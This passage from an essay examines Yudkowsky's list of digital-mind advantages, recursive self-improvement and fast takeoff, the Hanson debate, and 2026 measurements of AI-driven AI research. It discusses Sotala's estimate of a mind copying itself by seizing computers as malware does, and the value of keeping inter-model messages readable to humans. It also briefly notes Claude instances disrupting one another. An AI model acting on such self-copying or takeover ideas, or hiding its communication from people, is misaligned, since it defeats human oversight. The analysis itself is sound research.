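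After the researchers trained a small adapter, the second copy did about as well using both its own cache and the first copy's as it would have after reading the full passage. Every attempt to share between models from different families failed.

Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) had more success across different models in *Latent Cache Flow*. In early experiments, their system for translating and compressing caches was 8.5 times faster than communication by text. But faster exchange doesn't necessarily improve thinking. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which an internal channel matched text but never beat it, and another in which agents could seem to communicate while the channel carried very little information.

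Outside such experiments, agents still communicate in words. Deng and colleagues say this is true of every deployed system of this kind, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim. Text is slower and loses information, but any model can read it. People can read it too, which gives developers a safety reason to keep it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this argument about a single model's written reasoning, and it applies at least as well to messages between models.

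### Copying

The 2002 list does not include copying. Elsewhere, LOGI comes closest in a remark about sending the contents of a sensory modality to "a duplicate modality" on another computer, but this duplicates only one part of a mind that is spread over several machines.

Sotala traces the idea of copying whole minds to the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and a 2008 article. An *upload* is a human mind moved onto a computer. Hanson argued that employers could copy whichever upload would work for the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that kind. Wages would fall to the cost of running the hardware, and the copies would be poor individually but could control great wealth as a group.

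Sotala also applies the argument to AI. Raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, while copying a digital mind costs only the price of the hardware to run it. He estimates that a mind could make 12,000 copies of itself if it could take over as many computers as the best malware does. The estimate assumes that personal computers are a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and that the mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, fewer than many estimates for the brain.

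Copying also strengthens other advantages. A mind could test changes to its design on thousands of copies and delete the ones that got worse. Copies with the same goals and no interest in their own survival could cooperate without having to police one another. Sotala doesn't think copying guarantees this benefit, because uploads that cooperated no better than people do might only drive down one another's wages.

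In 2026 companies routinely copy AI models, training a model once and running the same weights on many machines. Current hardware also handles many conversations more efficiently than one very fast one, because a chip that has read the weights from memory can use them for several users at once. Running a single large mind of the kind Yudkowsky described has so far been less economical.

Copies of one model can still disrupt one another, as instances of Claude did during Sumner's port of Bun. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a hundred of them may all miss the same error.

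### The later lists

Three later works also list the advantages of digital minds. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) is a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, and philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book about AI that surpasses people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the third, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for general readers.

| List | Keeps from 2002 | Drops as separate items | Adds |
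|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, human handicaps | Speed, more hardware, new senses, adjustable motives, sharing of skills | Blending deliberate and automatic thought; exact digital hardware | Copying, perfect cooperation, freedom from social biases |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Serial speed, more hardware, editing one's own design | New senses, direct sharing of thoughts | Copying, shared goals, faster internal signals, better rationality |
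| Bostrom | Speed, more hardware, editing, shared memories, new senses | Freedom from misoptimizations; the catch-all | Copying, shared goals, storage, reliability |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Speed, more hardware, self-improvement | New senses | Copying, larger memory |

All four include copying. Similarity to the 2002 list doesn't prove that a later author took an item from it, because several people could easily have noticed that chips are faster than neurons. Sotala does cite the printed version of LOGI for new sensory modalities, including the codic one. He cites work going back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 for the idea that fast digital researchers could speed up computer design.

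Writers have become more cautious about the speed comparison. Bostrom repeats the ratio of ten million, using the same figures of 200 Hz for neurons and 2 GHz for processors. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand transistor operations for each firing of a neuron, which reduces the ratio to about 10,000. Current models write much less than 10,000 times as fast as people talk.

Sotala thought that the importance of these advantages would depend on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to understand and modify. If hardware improves faster than software, the first digital minds could have far more computing power than they need, and could immediately use it to think faster or make copies. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind, designing new senses and transferring skills could all be slow.

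Developers can now change a model's behaviour through training without understanding how the model works, though they can't always predict what else will change. Copying a model requires only enough hardware to run the copies, with no need to understand or modify it. This may be why copying became routine while the direct sharing of thoughts remains experimental.

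## Recursive self-enhancement and the argument for a fast takeoff

Nine of the ten advantages would make a mind better at something. The tenth, recursive self-enhancement, applies when one of those things is improving minds, because each gain can then help produce the next. Yudkowsky gives it its own section in LOGI, and in the next section he uses it to argue that AI would not stay near human ability for long. Writers on AI now call the move from roughly human ability to far beyond it *takeoff*.

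### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides a process of improvement into an *improver* and a *content base*, the material it works on. In a *weakly self-improving* process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows. Growth can still speed up, because pieces of content reinforce one another. Natural selection worked this way on the genes of early humans. Adaptations for language and intelligence made further adaptations possible, but the process of selection did not improve. His other example is human culture, which grew exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, while human brains hardly changed.

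In a *strongly self-improving* process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knows of no natural process that does this.

An AI would become a seed AI gradually. At first, its programmers create every part of it. Suppose the AI then rewrites the routine that searches its memory. The routine is now partly the AI's own work, so anything that later makes the AI smarter, including further work by the programmers, may enable it to rewrite the routine again. This second rewrite need not lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, its rewrites will probably improve it much less in total than the programmers' work does.

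Yudkowsky argues that we can't infer from the history of culture that a seed AI's early progress will be at least exponential, or that its later progress will be at most exponential. Culture grew exponentially because a powerful improver of constant strength was working on it, whereas a seed AI starts with a weak improver whose strength changes. He also says that self-improvement doesn't remove the need to build intelligence first.

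### The domino question

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a row of dominoes. The size of any one improvement matters less than whether it triggers others, and whether those trigger more. He gives no formula, but a simple sum illustrates the idea. Suppose each improvement triggers, on average, r more of the same size. For r below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

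The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. The total has no limit when r is 1 or more. A small change in r makes a large difference to the total when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20, although no single improvement is bigger.

The sum leaves out time, so a chain of improvements can be endless and still slow. If r is exactly 1 and each round takes a year, the AI makes one improvement a year forever, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If r is 1.1, the yearly gain takes about seven years to double.

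Yudkowsky doesn't estimate anything like r. He writes that nobody knows the threshold at which open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be afterwards. But he thinks the threshold could be low, since evolution eventually produced general intelligence without having any itself.

### The coincidence argument

The argument for takeoff begins with evolution. *Homo sapiens* is a young species compared with *Homo erectus*, and Yudkowsky sees no sign that evolution had reached a ceiling. People observe intelligence at the human level because humans were the first species smart enough to study it. If intelligence has a basic limit, it would be "an astonishing coincidence" for the limit to lie at that same level.

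Yudkowsky next argues that even if human evolution had stalled, a limit on what natural selection can do with neurons need not apply to programmers working with transistors. Transistors are faster, and a project can buy more of them. He adds that strong self-improvement need not keep to the pace of evolution or culture. He concludes that AI could stay at the human level for an extended period only if something blocked every route to improvement at exactly that point.

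Yudkowsky had once taken that possibility more seriously. In *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he answered the philosopher Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted it would lead immediately to superintelligence. Yudkowsky granted that nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, and that this level might be a universal bottleneck. Anyone guessing where AIs would stop "could do worse" than to guess there. He thought an AI with an unlucky combination of hardware and efficiency might stay at the human level for years, though ten at most. In LOGI, he doesn't say how long "an extended period" is.

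The coincidence argument works well against a permanent ceiling at the human level, but it is weaker as an argument about speed. An AI could improve steadily and take 20 years to go from the ability of a poor researcher to that of the best one without any coincidence. Progress through the human range would be fast only if that range were narrow compared with the pace of improvement, and the premises about evolution don't establish this.

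AI might also slow down near the human level because language models learn largely from human writing and people judge much of the models' work. This issue did not come up for Yudkowsky because he was considering an AI that engineers would design from parts.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads, had objected to Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement in the same mailing-list discussion of 1998. He thought that the long history of human improvement was the best available guide, and he drew three lessons from it:

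- Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy, valuable ones first, so the remaining ones are harder.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself alone.
- Big, easy wins are rare, and most growth comes from many small improvements.

The sum above shows how much the first of these could matter. Growth would be endless if r stayed at 1.2, but if r starts there and falls by a tenth with each round as the easy gains run out, the total levels off at about 8.

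In his reply, Yudkowsky accepted that human genetic evolution had proceeded by small steps, but only for the past 50,000 years. Before that he saw long periods of stability and sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He saw the same pattern in AI, where a few big wins stood out among many failures. One of those wins was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky argued that each gain in intelligence either produces enough efficiency to sustain further gains or doesn't, so he expected a seed AI to alternate between bottlenecks and sharp "snaps".

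Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson also denied that self-enhancement was new, since a culture can change itself by choosing what to teach its children. He added that past breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in level, and that the number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

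Hanson's point about culture makes the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement less sharp. Writing and schooling made people better at research, so the people making improvements were themselves improving. But no culture could redesign the brain, so an AI that could redesign its own equivalent would have a way to improve itself that culture lacked.

The later history of AI gives some support to both men on the question of big wins. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, can be described on a page, but a company that has that description still needs a large team and years of small improvements to build a leading model.

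Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected many projects to trade and copy improvements, so that none would get far ahead of the rest, but Yudkowsky thought one might. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron released slightly more than one further neutron on average. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he restated the issue as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional mental work a mind gets back when it spends its effort on building better minds. He saw human evolution as evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but said the question was still open and needed proper models.

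### The epochs of AI-driven improvement

To judge how far such a process has gone, LOGI divides AI development into four *epochs* according to how much of the improvement comes from the AI and how much from its programmers.

| Epoch | The AI's part | The programmers' part |
|---|---|---|
| First | Optimises code as a compiler does | All design |
| Second | Improves a handful of components, without noticeably speeding up the project | Nearly all improvement |
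| Third | Does a significant share of the work | Their creativity drives almost all overall progress |
| Fourth | Makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as people | They are better at it, or have more time for it |

Yudkowsky points out that the scale is incomplete. The obvious next epochs are one in which the AI contributes as much as people and one in which it contributes more. He left them out because AI researchers generally considered the subject taboo.

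A companion scale describes the improvements themselves. At the lowest level, the AI applies a fixed set of routines until they yield no further improvements. At the second, more computing power yields more improvements, but the amount needed rises exponentially. At the third, the AI can always see many possible improvements, most of them minor, but only the programmers can open up new areas of design. At the fourth, the AI's own improvements sometimes open up such areas.

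Yudkowsky was describing an AI that edits its own code, but in 2026 models mostly help people build their successors. When Claude writes code for a training run, the code doesn't change the Claude that wrote it, and the benefit goes to a later version. Each round of improvement therefore requires a new training run, which costs money, takes time and involves human decisions. This process still counts as strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense if the better model then does better research.

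### AI research by AI in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements and added tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's explanation of the method, notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

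The same update included tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up research inside a company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without that extra help would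 have been 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI raised it by two-thirds.

This is the most direct evidence of the feedback Yudkowsky described, but outsiders can check little of it. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. If the doubling is real, it resembles the jumps in growth rate that Hanson found in history.

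Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested more closely how well models do one part of research, which is choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They gave models eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test only described experiments, and a fixed second model wrote the code and ran them, which limited the effect of coding skill on the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

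Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models were reaching an expert's result much sooner, but their progress beyond it had not sped up. This difference is important for the domino question because a long chain of improvements needs new gains as well as quicker ways to reach familiar ones.

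Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions. It found none whose main component was missing from the existing literature. This would put the models on the third level of Yudkowsky's companion scale, where the AI identifies many improvements but people open up new areas. But the human experts' solutions contained no such inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

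*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI models can invent. Epoch AI chose a recent training method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find something equally good. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time, the models achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain. The test covers only one invention, and a human researcher given the same assignment might well fail too, since the original inventors chose their own problem.

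These results put the systems of 2026 in the third epoch for research as a whole. They do a large share of the work, but people still supply most of the new directions. On well-defined problems with quick, reliable scores, the systems have reached the fourth epoch and in places passed it, since Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best experts. The scores matter a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

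None of this settles whether the returns are high enough for progress to sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain because researchers also need to run experiments, and extra labour helps less when they have to wait for computing power. A doubling of speed rules out the strictest versions of this objection, but Davidson still finds it plausible that the shortage of computing power will matter later.

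### Human equivalence as a "chimera"

Yudkowsky summed up his case in LOGI by calling human-equivalent AI a *chimera*, in the sense of both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. He thought AI could stay below or above the human level for a long time, but not at it. He also saw no reason to expect an AI to have the same balance of abilities as a human.

He was right about the balance. Models that compete with experts at designing experiments still fall short at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their successors also failed to meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real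 work?*

This unevenness makes his claim about time harder to test, because AI doesn't reach the human level at any single moment. Yudkowsky used *infrahuman* for AI that is like a human mind but weaker, and suggested identifying it by asking whether people who talk to it recognise a mind at the other end. Many users of ChatGPT would have said yes soon after its release in November 2022. Four years later, AI is far ahead of most people in some kinds of work and behind them in others. Yudkowsky could reply that AI has been infrahuman for most of that period, and that he expected this might last. Four years is also well within the ten he allowed in 1998.

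Progress is easier to measure on a single ability. On Jaffe and Sherburn's recent trend, a model would take about six months to go from half the best experts' efficiency to twice their efficiency, and almost two and a half years to do the same for the quality of the final result. Both figures cover only a narrow band around the best experts, much narrower than the full range of human ability.

Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check them, as in mathematics and much of programming. The slower abilities, such as choosing a new research direction, are harder to train this way because success is vague or takes years to confirm. AI may therefore remain near or below the human level for longer in these areas. This could happen without the coincidence that Yudkowsky thought would be needed to keep AI near the human level for long.
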